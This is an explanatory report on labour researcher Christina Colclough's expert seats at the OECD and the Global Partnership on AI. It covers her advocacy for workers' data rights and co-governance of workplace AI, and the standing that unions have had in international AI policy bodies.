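# Christina Colclough's expert roles at the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

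## The seats Colclough held and what each allowed her to do

Christina Colclough is a labour researcher who works on digital technology at work and how unions can respond to it. She led future-of-work policy at UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, where she wrote the union movement's first principles on workers' data rights and AI ethics. She later founded the Why Not Lab, a consultancy for unions and governments.

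Colclough came to AI policy through union work. According to her profile page at FAOS, the University of Copenhagen's employment relations research centre, she worked there from 2001 to 2007, coordinating two research projects before she began a PhD. She then became general secretary of the Nordic Financial Unions, head of EU affairs at UNI Europa, and UNI Global Union's lead on the future of work. From there she joined two expert groups at the OECD and, in 2020, a committee of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

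### The OECD and its trade union channel

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris. Its member governments use it to compare policies, commission research and agree on common standards. Its AI principles are soft law, meaning that states endorse them but nobody can enforce them in court. The OECD Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, makes formal decisions. Committees of government delegates, including one for digital policy, sit below the Council, and working parties and informal expert groups sit below the committees. Both of Colclough's OECD seats were in the informal groups.

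Unions take part in this structure through the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), a union organisation independent of the OECD. In early 2020 it represented 59 national union confederations, according to the OECD's booklet of biographies for an expert meeting that February. Its consultative status lets unions present their views but not vote. TUAC also nominates people to the OECD's AI expert groups, as do three parallel bodies for business, civil society and the internet's technical community.

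### AIGO

In 2018 the digital policy committee formed an informal expert group, AIGO, to lay the groundwork for a set of AI principles. The OECD lists 55 members, 33 of them from national governments and the European Commission. The rest came from the four stakeholder bodies or were invited individually, from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Harvard. Colclough was one of TUAC's two members, listed under her UNI title of Director of Platform and Agency Workers, Digitalisation and Trade. The other was Anna Byhovskaya, a senior policy adviser at TUAC.

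AIGO drafted the proposal that became the basis of the OECD AI Principles, but only governments could adopt the principles, which they did in May 2019. Colclough could argue about definitions and wording before those governments had settled on a text, which is probably the most useful time for an outsider to take part. She did not hold any of the group's leading posts. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired it, and four other members moderated its subgroups on what AI is and on the life cycle of an AI system.

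Colclough belonged to the earlier, informal AIGO. Since early 2022 the OECD has used the same initials for its Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance, an official body whose delegates are mainly national officials responsible for AI policy, according to the OECD's page on the working party. Her AIGO membership therefore does not mean that she sat among government delegates on a standing OECD body.

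### Member or observer in ONE AI

The committee decided to repeat the experiment, and in July 2019 it agreed to create a network of experts called ONE AI. The network first met in February 2020, and the committee has renewed its mandate every year since. It is divided into expert groups on particular subjects. Governments and the stakeholder bodies, including TUAC, nominate experts, and each group's co-chairs decide whether to invite them. The OECD Secretariat can also bring in experts to fill gaps.

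Colclough was in the network from the start. The February 2020 booklet lists her as a member, still as a UNI director. A later, undated OECD profile, *Christina Colclough*, lists her as founder of the Why Not Lab and as a "ONE AI Observer" for trade unions in the Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability, but the biography further down the same page calls her a member of the network. So do the OECD's *Christina Jayne Colclough*, a speaker biography for a 2021 conference, and three biographies from outside the OECD: the RSA's *Christina Colclough*, the Carnegie Council's *Christina J. Colclough* and FEPS's *Christina Colclough*.

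Many of these biographies call Colclough a "member", but several share whole sentences, so they probably derive from a single text that she supplied. The OECD's own classification of its experts lists her as an observer, which is better evidence of her status when the OECD compiled the profile. Most likely, she began as a member and the OECD reclassified her at some point, perhaps when she left UNI.

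The difference between members and observers hardly matters. Under the OECD's terms of reference for the network (OECD, 2024), both have the same role in practice, except that members may get priority for places if a meeting room is too small. Since the groups meet mostly by video, this exception cannot have disadvantaged observers much. The OECD posted these terms in July 2024, well after Colclough joined, and earlier rules may have distinguished the two roles differently.

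The observer label does not mean that union experts have lower standing either. The OECD's *Andrew Pakes* lists Pakes, a senior official of the British union Prospect, as a full member. A quota in the 2024 terms might explain Colclough's status. Each stakeholder body can appoint up to two people to an expert group, and any others it adds count as observers. It is unclear whether TUAC had already filled its places in the risk and accountability group.

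The limits of the whole network mattered more. It is advisory and cannot take official decisions or issue guidance in the OECD's name. A typical expert group meets every six to eight weeks for about 90 minutes, and participants are unpaid. They can suggest agenda items and guest speakers, comment on drafts and argue their case in meetings, but the Secretariat writes the reports. The co-chairs look for full consensus but can accept a rough one, in which a broad majority agrees and only a minority objects. A lone trade unionist who disagreed could therefore delay a text, and might get the disagreement noted in the report, but could not block the text.

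Two other rules affect how far Colclough can be said to represent unions there. Experts must exercise their judgment regardless of the interests of whoever secured their appointment, so a TUAC nominee is not bound by TUAC's instructions. Participation is also usually tied to a job, and when an expert changes employer, the Secretariat and the nominating body decide whether to keep or replace them. Colclough's profile still lists her under "Trade unions" even though she left her union job for her own consultancy, which suggests that the OECD continued to treat her as a union voice.

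The terms also partly explain why so little of what she said in these meetings is public. The Secretariat records the meetings for its own use and may publish a summary, but it attributes remarks only if the speaker agrees. Participants may not use the discussions or working papers for other purposes.

### The labour seat on GPAI's Steering Committee

Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI on 15 June 2020 with the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The OECD hosted its secretariat, but GPAI was a separate entity with its own members and experts until 2024, when it joined with the OECD's AI work. It concentrated on applied projects and left writing high-level norms to others. Membership created no legal obligations.

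The GPAI Council, made up of ministers or their deputies from the member governments, had final authority. The experts, who numbered between 100 and 150 by late 2021, worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The Steering Committee sat between the Council and the experts. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), it had five government and six non-government representatives, and its job was to carry out the Council's direction, including by developing work plans and establishing working groups.

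Colclough took the committee's labour seat at GPAI's first summit, in Montreal on 3 and 4 December 2020. ActuIA, an AI trade publication, listed her for "Labour / Social Partners" among the newly elected members, alongside Ashley Llorens for science, Francesca Rossi for industry and Carly Kind for civil society. The government members were France, Canada, the United States, Italy and Japan. Joanna Shields (2020), the committee's co-chair, also described Colclough as the "newly elected labour and trade union representative" in *Why This Matters*, the speech that opened the experts' plenary on 4 December. Shields quoted a comment of Colclough's that had stayed with her: "We have a right to be human."

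The labour seat was elected, but unions as organisations did not fill it. Governments nominated GPAI's experts, or the experts nominated themselves, and they took part as individuals. Self-nomination opened only in 2021, after Colclough's election, so she probably joined another way, perhaps through a government's nomination. All the experts voted for their chair, but GPAI's rules are less clear about who voted for the labour seat. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a revision from near the end of the period, put the experts' support centres in charge of running the election and required the winners to represent the views of all GPAI experts, not only those of their own sector. On paper, then, the labour representative had a labour background but spoke for a body of mostly academic and industry experts, and TUAC had no formal part in the arrangement.

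This was nevertheless the strongest position Colclough held in any of these bodies, because the Steering Committee decided some things for itself. Under the 2022 terms it:

- wrote guidance for the working groups on how to develop project proposals;
- assembled the proposals into an annual work plan, and could change them after consulting the group concerned;
- assigned experts to working groups;
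- proposed which groups to create, keep or close.

The Executive Council, made up of officials from all the member governments, then had to approve the work plan and any change to the list of groups. The committee met about twice a year. It voted only if somebody objected, and a decision then needed a two-thirds majority. If the same rule applied to the eleven seats of Colclough's time, she could have forced a vote by objecting, but would have needed three other members to vote with her to block a proposal. The six non-government members would have needed the votes of at least two governments to pass one.

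It is unclear when she left the committee. The OECD's 2021 conference biography and Platform.coop's undated *Christina Colclough* both list her as a current member, but such biographies often aren't updated when a post ends. The list of experts in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* of November 2022 omits her, Kind and Llorens. The three may have left by then, or they may have been omitted because the list is arranged by working group and they belonged to none.

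### The Future of Work working group

Colclough is not named in the published lists of GPAI's Future of Work working group, although its subject matches hers. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020) lists the group's co-chairs, subgroup leaders and members, and the November 2022 annual report lists its experts. The group did include trade unionists. Oliver Suchy of the German Trade Union Confederation is on both lists, and in 2020 he belonged to the subgroup on working conditions, the one closest to Colclough's field.

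Her documented link to the group is her seat on the Steering Committee, which guided the group's work plan. Through it she could influence which projects the group took on and who joined the group. She could also see some of the work in progress, since under the 2022 terms the working groups sent drafts or progress reports to the committee for comment. But the experts who led a project gave final approval to its report, and the group remained responsible for the contents.

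The group's first report, which gave early findings from 53 cases of AI in use at work, dates from November 2020, before the committee formally took shape at the December summit. Colclough's committee seat therefore cannot explain the report's finding that industrial uses of AI call for more dialogue with the "social partners", meaning unions and employers' organisations, though she would have agreed with it.

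She later joined the board of the Partnership on AI, a separate non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups.

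## What she argued for: workers' data rights and shared control of workplace systems

Colclough had written down much of her programme before she took on any of these roles. In 2017, the year before the OECD formed AIGO, UNI Global Union issued ten principles on workers' data and another ten on ethical AI. Both sets appeared under the union's name alone. Her biographies credit her with writing them, as did the host who introduced her talk in Carnegie Council's *L'IA comme outil d'autonomisation des travailleurs, avec Christina J. Colclough* (2020). The credit is probably right because she led UNI's work on the subject, but the demands were also the official position of a federation that represented more than 20 million workers.

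### The UNI principles

UNI Global Union's *Top 10 Principles for Workers’ Data Privacy and Protection* argues above all that workers and their union representatives should be able to see, influence, correct and delete the data that employers collect on them. Under these principles, employers should collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, and should tell workers before installing a monitoring system. They should explain important decisions based on data, such as whom to hire, including when the data comes from outside the company. They should never track anyone's location continuously. Platform workers should be able to take their ratings to a competing platform. Employers should not be able to justify collecting data by citing workers' consent, because people whose jobs depend on agreeing can hardly refuse.

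Much of this came from existing data protection rules. UNI Global Union listed among its sources a 2015 Council of Europe recommendation on employment data and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. On the page announcing its *10 Principles for Workers' Data Rights and Privacy* (2017), the union claimed to be filling an "enormous gap". This was slightly overstated, because the International Labour Organization (ILO) had published a code of practice on workers' personal data in 1997, which UNI's text cites.

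UNI added a role for unions. Workers who suspected that monitoring violated their privacy or dignity could call for a veto, which would last until the employer had proved otherwise in writing and the workers had accepted the proof. A joint body would govern the company's data and include shop stewards (the union's workplace representatives) trained in the subject. Unions would write these terms into collective agreements. Where there was no collective bargaining, the employer was supposed to set up the joint body. This is an obvious weakness, because it leaves the workers with the least protection relying on the employer's goodwill.

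The companion document, UNI Global Union's *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is broader. The full Spanish version, *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, includes a right to have a human review automated decisions, a duty to consult workers before introducing AI, retraining for those it displaces, and a ban on autonomous weapons. Each system would have an "ethical black box" that recorded its decisions and the reasons for them. UNI also wanted global and regional bodies to oversee AI, with unions among their members.

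One of the less practical ideas was UNI's suggestion to build an algorithm called "8798" into AI systems, named after the ILO's conventions 87 and 98 on the rights to organise and to bargain collectively. If a system failed this check, it would shut down. UNI did not explain how software could detect a violation of the right to organise, and it is hard to see how it could.

The OECD later added the AI principles to its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The entry, *Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI*, carries a disclaimer that the OECD neither vets nor endorses the tools it lists, and it includes no examples of anyone using the principles.

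### The stages of workplace data

After founding the Why Not Lab, Colclough turned the list of demands into a sequence that a union could negotiate step by step. Colclough (2020), in *Workers’ rights*, divided the life of workplace data into four stages and attached demands to each:

- Collection: workers should know which tools gather data about them and from what sources, and should be able to reject some of them. Their shop stewards should see the resulting data.
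- Analysis: workers should have access to the inferences that software draws about them, such as profiles and predictions, and be able to correct, block or delete them.
- Storage: workers need stronger rights before their data leaves the country, because trade agreements on the "free flow of data" could let companies move it to wherever privacy law is weakest.
- Off-boarding, meaning deletion, sale or transfer: workers should know what the employer passes on and to whom, and be able to object or block it. They should also be able to have data deleted once it has served its original purpose.

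Colclough emphasized analysis most, because this is where data starts to affect people's pay, hours and jobs. She described the lack of rights over inferences as a gap in the law. She acknowledged that the gap is only partial in Europe, because the GDPR treats an inference as personal data if it can be used to identify the person concerned. She also pointed out that a union can coordinate its members' individual requests for their data. A few hundred workers' files might show a pattern in how a company treats its staff that would be hard to see in one file.

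She later produced a guide, *The Data Lifecycle at Work* (2025), with the German foundation FES and Public Services International (PSI), a federation of public service unions. It makes the storage demand more definite by calling for employers to keep data in the jurisdiction where the workers are employed. It also treats access as a separate stage, combines storage with off-boarding, and warns that data can pass through the stages in any order.

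In one of the guide's training exercises, management makes staff install an app on their own phones that clocks them in when they come within five metres of the entrance. One suggested reply is that nurses helping patients to their cars, or teachers supervising a playground, would lose paid time whenever they stepped outside. I guess the exercise is useful because the fault is in an ordinary rule about working time, which people can spot without technical knowledge.

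Colclough also wanted workers to use data themselves. In *Towards Workers' Data Collectives* (2020), she proposed that they pool information about their pay, hours and conditions in a body with its own statutes and an elected board. The collective could, for example, compare hours worked with hours paid to find wage theft, and could refuse to share data with firms that help employers fight unions. A public regulator would audit it and settle disputes. The proposal could build on existing projects, including the drivers' cooperative Driver's Seat and WeClock, an app for workers to record their own working conditions, developed in a lab she had led. But she admitted that the necessary laws and institutions were mostly missing. The proposal also depends on the rights discussed earlier, since workers cannot pool data that their employer withholds.

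### How co-governance would work

Colclough tied data rights to co-governance because knowing what a system does is of limited use to workers who have no say in whether the employer uses it. Under co-governance, workers' representatives and management assess systems together before and after the employer introduces them. In her 2020 article, the two sides ask whether a system does what it is supposed to, whether it is biased, whether it complies with the law and what trade-offs they have agreed. They also record the predicted and actual results. She reasoned that employers cannot judge fairness alone, because what seems fair to them may not seem fair to staff.

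Colclough added to the model after the EU adopted its AI Act, which she thought too weak on workers' rights. In *Protecting Workers' Rights in Digitalised Workplaces*, she proposed requiring employers to prove that a system does no harm, instead of requiring workers to prove that it does. She also proposed a right to be free from "algorithmic manipulation", which would let workers reject AI systems altogether.

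Suppose a supermarket chain wants to buy software that scores its cashiers and uses the scores to assign shifts.

1. Before the purchase, managers and shop stewards assess the software together. Management discloses its purpose, the data it uses, the inferences it draws and what the supplier can do with the data. The stewards discover that the score counts sick days, and object that this would penalise disabled staff.
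2. The two sides negotiate limits. The chain removes sick days from the score, agrees not to use scores in disciplinary cases, and forbids the supplier to resell the data. Both sides write down how they expect the software to affect people's hours.
3. Six months after the launch they compare the results with those expectations, and find that older cashiers have lost more hours than anyone predicted. The chain now has to show that the software is not discriminating against them.
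4. If it cannot, it must change the software or stop using it.

The last step is the least developed part of the proposal. UNI's 2017 principles gave workers a temporary veto on grounds of privacy and dignity, and Colclough's later article gave them an "ultimate right" to reject a system. It is unclear in both cases who would settle a dispute over whether the right applied, or whether one cashier could exercise it against the wishes of the others. The model also demands a lot of shop stewards. Colclough recognised that many don't know which systems their companies use, and that managers often don't understand these systems either. PSI has since produced training material for union negotiators, including a guide to co-governance on seven themes.

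Colclough cited an OECD report as evidence that consultation works. According to the report, the effects on productivity and working conditions were best in workplaces that consult their workers about new technology. But companies that consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways, so the consultation may not be the cause. Consultation also falls short of the shared control she proposes.

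### The OECD panel of February 2021

Colclough had a chance to make this case on 5 February 2021, when she spoke on an OECD panel about the ethics of workplace AI. The event page, OECD's *Ethics of AI in the workplace*, lists the other speakers as the labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano, Sylvain Duranton of the consultancy BCG Gamma, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute and the OECD's Angelica Salvi Del Pero. They were to discuss which safeguards would make AI at work transparent, safe and accountable. The page includes the questions for the panel but doesn't report what the speakers said. The OECD's profile of Colclough lists an hour-long video of the session, but there appears to be no published transcript or summary, so her published work remains the best guide to her views at the time.

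There is slightly more evidence that her writing reached the OECD's staff. *Using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (Salvi Del Pero, Wyckoff and Vourch, 2022) lists her essay on data collectives and her 2021 piece on audits and impact assessments in its references. It does not name her among the experts thanked, but it does not name Whittaker or Duranton either. At least one OECD author therefore knew her work and had shared a panel with her. But the citations don't show that she changed anyone's mind, and OECD working papers do not represent the organisation's official views.

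### Public procurement as leverage

Collective bargaining starts when an employer has chosen a system or is about to. More recently, Colclough has argued for acting earlier, through the contracts public bodies use to buy technology. She and Hannah Johnston set out the idea in a briefing first published in *Algorithmic Rule*, a book the think tank FEPS lists under November 2025. In June 2026, she made the case to a wider audience with Jan Willem Goudriaan, general secretary of the European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU), and Simon Vinge, chief economist of a Swedish union. EPSU sponsored their article, Social Europe's *Europe’s €2 Trillion Lever* (2026).

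Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, more than 14 per cent of GDP. The three authors want them to use this money to influence which systems companies build. A supplier would have to account for the environmental impact of its product, open it to inspection and keep the data under European jurisdiction. Before anyone used the product, union and citizens' representatives would help write an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, which the buyer would update and publish. The authors believe that existing procurement law allows all this.

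This would give unions some influence over a system while the supplier still had a reason to change it. If enough public buyers asked for the same features, suppliers might also include them in what they sell to private companies. But the €2 trillion covers everything from roads to hospital food. The authors assume that a significant part goes on digital systems but don't estimate how much, so the real leverage is smaller than the total implies.

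The European Parliament has partly moved towards their position. In September 2025 it asked for a review of the procurement rules that would allow wider use of social criteria, according to the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Public procurement* (2026). DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, instead called for simpler procedures and warned that a blanket preference for European suppliers would raise costs and limit access to innovation. Colclough and her co-authors do not think that buying European is enough, so that warning only partly applies to them. The call for simplicity is harder for them to answer, because small municipalities would have to check every condition they add, and many would probably struggle to do it properly.

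### Whether data rights distract unions

Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024), who share Colclough's concern for workers, made a more basic criticism. In *What do data rights do for workers?*, they argued that data rights can draw unions' attention away from the underlying problem that workers have too little power. These rights mostly belong to individuals and focus on the technology. A union that pursues them may also come to accept that employers will monitor everyone, and so help to legitimise systems it ought to resist.

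Dencik and her co-authors interviewed senior officials from 15 British unions in 2021 and reviewed six union documents from 2018 to 2021. They chose unions that seemed relevant, partly through existing contacts, and deliberately looked beyond the gig economy. Many officials found data rights useful, particularly where they had no collective agreement. Others were uneasy, including one who said that a seat at the table might let a union control a system from the start, but that taking it would in a sense mean approving the system. Another thought that with stronger labour relations, unions could treat data like any other workplace issue.

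The interviews are good evidence that union officials worry about this distraction, but weaker evidence that it happens, because the study did not compare unions that invested in data rights with similar unions that didn't. The researchers also acknowledge that Britain is a hard case, with weak labour regulation and tight restrictions on unions.

Colclough's version avoids part of the criticism. She wants unions to negotiate data rights collectively, and Dencik and her co-authors themselves cite her among those calling for collective governance. Her later proposals also include the right to refuse digital systems, so she doesn't treat them as inevitable. Some British unions had already bargained this way. The Communication Workers Union accepted a scanning system at Royal Mail on condition that the data would not affect pay, and Unison and Prospect negotiated limits on tracking in the Environment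 Agency's vans.

But she doesn't fully explain how workers would get the power to make employers share control. An employer who refuses to negotiate over wages is unlikely to agree to share control of its software. The transport union TSSA won limits on vehicle trackers but could not get an agreement on body-worn cameras. An official from the Communication Workers Union complained that agreements aren't legally binding, so a company can drop them when they no longer suit it. Colclough would make co-governance compulsory by law. The German system lends this idea some support, because works councils there (elected bodies that represent employees) have legal rights to take part in decisions on workplace technology. But to get such a law passed elsewhere, unions would need much of the political strength they currently lack.

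### What EU data rights have achieved at work

Workers in Europe have already tested the individual part of this programme. *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, examines lawsuits in which Uber and Ola ride-hailing drivers used the GDPR to demand their data. With help from a union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, the drivers won landmark rulings that gave them access to information about pay and dismissals, but they could not use the rulings to reduce harm systematically.

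Some companies released data in formats that computers could not read, or claimed that their methods were trade secrets. Uber gave drivers data on their driving in 2019 and then stopped, and the drivers could not tell whether it no longer collected the data or was withholding it. Companies rarely carried out or published the impact assessments that Colclough wanted unions to help write. But Salvi Del Pero and colleagues noted that cases under the GDPR had forced companies to reinstate workers dismissed solely on the basis of an algorithm.

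The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for app-based workers. It bans companies from processing some kinds of personal data, including data on workers' emotional states, and requires them to assess their automated systems every two years and share the results with workers' representatives. This is closer to co-governance, but the company still carries out the assessment, and the directive sets no clear standard for what counts as harmful. No member state had put the directive into effect when the Yale essay appeared, so the doubts raised in the essay were predictions. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that the directive will need unions to enforce it, because workers can rarely challenge their employers alone. About 77 per cent of workers across the EU do not belong to a union.

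The Yale essay also identifies a problem that better enforcement would not solve. Many systems rate workers against each other, so the standard moves as colleagues' behaviour changes. In the supermarket example, the cashiers might obtain the exact formula behind their scores and still be worse off. If the fastest get the best shifts, everyone who understands the formula has a reason to work faster, and nobody gains once they all do. The essay therefore recommends that lawmakers restrict harmful practices directly. Colclough's programme could include such restrictions, since she wants unions to negotiate red lines and politicians to ban the trade in predictions about people's behaviour, but the access rights she started with would not be enough to solve this problem.

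## Whether unions should have seats in international AI bodies

Colclough thought that workers' representatives should help write any laws that directly restrict harmful practices. She gave her reasons in *Keeping Work Human with Dr. Christina Colclough*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI. The episode's page has no date, but the interview probably took place in spring 2023, because she mentions ChatGPT and a forecast that 300 million jobs would disappear, a figure that began circulating that March. She spoke of her time on GPAI's "board" in the past tense, which suggests that she had left the Steering Committee by then.

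### Colclough's case for helping to write the rules

Colclough complained that AI laws and ethical principles deal with businesses, governments and consumers but neglect workers. "Where are the workers? Where's the labor market?" she asked. She said this was partly because many people no longer think of themselves as workers. At a talk in Chile, she asked who in the audience was a worker, and later who earned a wage from a company or organisation. Many more hands went up the second time.

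Colclough was also worried about who writes the detailed rules. At GPAI, she noticed governments talking more and more about standards and certification. Under the EU's draft AI Act, for example, certification would give a system access to the European market. She objected that a system that learns can change after it is certified, so somebody has to keep checking it. The bodies that write the standards are also closed to the public and, by her estimate, "99.9% industry dominated". She asked whether governments were in effect privatising regulation.

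The worry about standards bodies is reasonable, though the 99.9 per cent is not a measurement. Her contrast between the draft Act's treatment of workers and consumers was less convincing. She said that companies could assess their own systems for managing workers, while consumer products faced other requirements, but the draft let suppliers assess most high-risk systems themselves, including those used in lending and education.

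She proposed "inclusive governance", which extends co-governance from workers to anyone subject to a system. She thought technologists tend to reduce impact assessments to ticking boxes, and that academics, however clever, are too far from the work. Her example was the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the government resigned over a discriminatory system. She believed representatives of the people affected would have spotted the discrimination much earlier. That is plausible, but Dutch families complained for years before officials listened, so representatives without the power to stop the system might not have helped much.

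Most of Colclough's examples are about a single system in one workplace or country, but international bodies help decide early on what a responsible system has to do. If governments agree on certification requirements without hearing from unions, a shop steward who objects later will be arguing against a product that is already certified.

### Experts chosen by governments

GPAI's founders instead wanted people who knew about AI, and treated unions as one source of knowledge among several. An FAQ about GPAI on IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, lists labour and trade unions alongside science, industry, civil society, international organisations and the public sector. The merged GPAI has kept this approach. Under the merger's concept note, GPAI (2024), member governments nominate the experts, and the Secretariat can invite others to improve the balance of disciplines, stakeholders, regions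 and sexes.

GPAI's documents contain no defence of this arrangement against the union view, but there is a good case for it. Such a body needs answers to many empirical questions, such as whether a hiring tool discriminates, and a labour economist may know more about these than a union official. An expert who speaks only for herself can also change her mind during a meeting without first consulting an organisation, as a delegate may have to. Unions also don't represent all workers, whereas an elected government can at least claim to. Most workers in the EU don't belong to a union, and most workers in India have informal jobs, where unions are weaker still.

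Governments that nominate experts may choose people who suit them. In 2021 every GPAI member nominated one or two experts to the Future of Work working group, according to the group's report for that year. The two listed for the United States were Marianne Wanamaker, a labour economist, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Luckey knows a lot about building technology but has no obvious expertise in working conditions.

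Expertise also can't settle a conflict between groups with different interests. Researchers can measure how much faster warehouse staff work under a new system and how many more of them get hurt, but they can't work out from this how many injuries the extra speed is worth.

### Bargaining and binding law

Some union leaders doubt that international principles do much for workers. "Principles and codes of conduct are not sufficient; regulation is needed", said Veronica Nilsson, TUAC's general secretary, in TUAC's *Urgent action needed to guard against risks and harms from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nilsson presumably doesn't want unions to leave the OECD, since TUAC exists to take part in its work. But one could conclude from her remark that the few people in unions who understand AI should perhaps be bargaining with employers and lobbying for laws instead of improving the wording of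 OECD documents.

*AI for Fair Work Report* (Cant, Graham and colleagues, 2022) cites an inventory of 173 sets of AI principles, most of them unenforceable. It also cites a review of 84 sets in which solidarity was the least common of eleven recurring values.

Bargaining can change how a particular employer uses a technology. Cant and colleagues give the example of H&M's shops in Germany, where the union ver.di took part in negotiations over radio tags in order to prevent deskilling, faster work and tighter control by managers. In the OECD working paper *Shaping the transition*, Krämer and Cazes argue that social dialogue can generally ease technological change. But collective agreements cover only a limited part of the world's workforce.

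The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) wants binding rules at the international level too. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, its deputy general secretary, Eric Manzi, called for stronger national and international regulation of AI at work. Scoop's *AI Action Summit* lists the ITUC's demands:

- Workers and unions must help to decide how employers introduce and use AI.
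- Employers must not use AI to undermine the right to organise.
- Algorithms must not replace human oversight of decisions about jobs, pay and conditions.
- The ILO should adopt a binding convention on work for digital platforms.

The ILO is an attractive place for unions to focus because workers' delegates vote there alongside those of governments and employers. Its conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, but the OECD's principles are not binding at all.

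However, soft law is hard to separate from binding law. Cant and colleagues argue that debates over principles have often included the arguments that later shaped legislation. If nobody speaks for workers in those debates, the law can leave out their interests too. Cant and colleagues therefore want unions to help write principles, but insist that principles are no substitute for legislation. Whether helping to write them is a good use of a union's time depends on how much standing the union gets and whether it can change the text.

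### How much standing unions have had

Unions have been a small minority in the expert groups closest to Colclough's work.

| Expert group | Experts listed | From unions |
|---|---|---|
| AIGO, 2018–19 | 55 | 2 |
| GPAI Future of Work, 2021 | 34 | 1 |
| GPAI Future of Work, 2022 | 36 | 3 or 4 |
| GPAI Future of Work, 2023 | 25 | 3 |

TUAC had two members in AIGO, while the OECD's business committee had four, including people from IBM and Microsoft. The OECD list also names Kelly Ross of the American union federation AFL-CIO, who contributed for TUAC without being a member.

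The Future of Work group was more lopsided at first, with 25 scientists, seven people from industry and one trade unionist, Oliver Suchy, in 2021. By 2022 it had five people from industry and three from unions. GPAI's report for that year lists four people with union jobs, so GPAI probably classed one of them in another category. The four were Suchy, Nicolas Blanc of the French confederation CFE-CGC, Jenny Grensman of the Swedish Association of Graduate Engineers and Johan Moesgaard Andersen of the Danish Metal-Workers Union. All four worked for European unions, although the group had experts from Brazil, India and Mexico.

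The EU did no better, with only one trade unionist, Thiébaut Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation, on the expert group that wrote its ethics guidelines for AI. In LEF's *AI workers voice in Commission report on artificial intelligence* (2019), Weber complained that some industry members had pushed the group to underestimate the risks, but he still thought the result a good basis for European AI.

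In groups that work by consensus, who chooses the union members may matter more than how many there are. TUAC chose its own two people for AIGO. Governments nominated experts to the Future of Work group, so unions as organisations did not control who spoke for labour there, even as the number of union members rose.

The 2024 merger gave unions a more formal place in GPAI but less power. On the old Steering Committee, Colclough and the other non-government members had votes. Unions are now observers in the Plenary, the main working body, where they can join the discussion but governments decide by consensus on the work programme, new members and which reports to publish. Business and civil society have the same status. Unions can also send senior people to meetings of the ministerial Council.

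It is unclear whether trade unions sit on the new Steering Group, which prepares proposals for the Plenary but makes no decisions itself. Under the 2024 concept note, the group should include interested governments and the stakeholder groups, among them trade unions, and any of these may propose projects. But the interim group for the rest of 2024 consisted of governments, GPAI's expert support centres and the working group co-chairs. OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists business and civil society as members of the Steering Group but not unions, although it lists unions for the other two bodies. The list may just be incomplete, since it also omits the technical community.

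It is also unclear whether TUAC can still nominate experts. The OECD's terms for its expert network give it that role, but the concept note does not.

### Whether union seats changed the OECD's texts

The best evidence that a seat can help comes from the OECD AI Principles, because TUAC published its demands before AIGO started work. In November 2017 TUAC (2017) asked for "just transition" principles to accompany AI, borrowing an idea that unions had developed for climate policy. It published a longer list around the time of AIGO's first meeting in September 2018. TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* called for:

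- paid-for plans to help workers keep or change their jobs;
- a right to an explanation;
- audits for bias;
- fairer outcomes through collective bargaining;
- a union role in running training programmes.

TUAC also complained that many policy proposals started and ended with education and training.

The Principles of May 2019 went somewhat further. Under them, governments should ensure a "fair transition" for workers, "including through social dialogue", with training, support for people who lose their jobs and access to new opportunities. Governments should also work with stakeholders to make work safer, improve the quality of jobs and share the benefits of AI fairly. But these passages do not mention collective bargaining, a union role in running training, or workers' data, the subject of Colclough's principles for UNI.

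In UNI Global Union's announcement, Colclough said she was "proud to have been part of this work with TUAC" and that unions should now use the Principles to hold governments to account. UNI's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, called them "a much needed regulatory framework", which was too generous because nobody can enforce them. TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”* also welcomed the Principles, but listed subjects that needed more attention, including the algorithms that set pay on platforms, liability when machines harm workers, and standards for monitoring staff. TUAC also wanted stronger bargaining rights and a union presence in the OECD's new AI Observatory.

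There is no public record of who proposed the labour passages. The sequence of events is consistent with influence from TUAC's two members, Colclough and Anna Byhovskaya, and they probably helped to get the passages in. But similar wording might well have appeared without them, because others may also have wanted it. Germany's member of AIGO, Michael Schönstein, came from the labour ministry of a country where social dialogue is routine, and governments had already accepted the idea of a just transition in the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

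The 2024 revision of the OECD AI Principles did little for labour. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, it strengthened the Principles on safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information. Governments kept the commitments to social dialogue and a fair transition but still did not add collective bargaining.

Lack of access does not explain this, since Nilsson and two other union leaders took part in the ministerial meeting that adopted the revision, and TUAC had sent detailed comments and joined a consultation beforehand. TUAC's *OECD Ministerial Council overlooks collective bargaining and social dialogue* (2024) criticises the meeting as a whole. At the following year's meeting, TUAC and the business committee co-hosted a roundtable on AI at work, and TUAC again called for unions to be actively involved (TUAC, 2025).

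Unions had another chance with the OECD's guidance on how companies should identify and deal with harms from AI, released in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), the Australian contact point for the OECD's rules on multinational companies (AusNCP) praised the guidance as the most comprehensive of its kind. TUAC had supported the project from the start. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes two years of lobbying by civil society groups and unions for a strong text.

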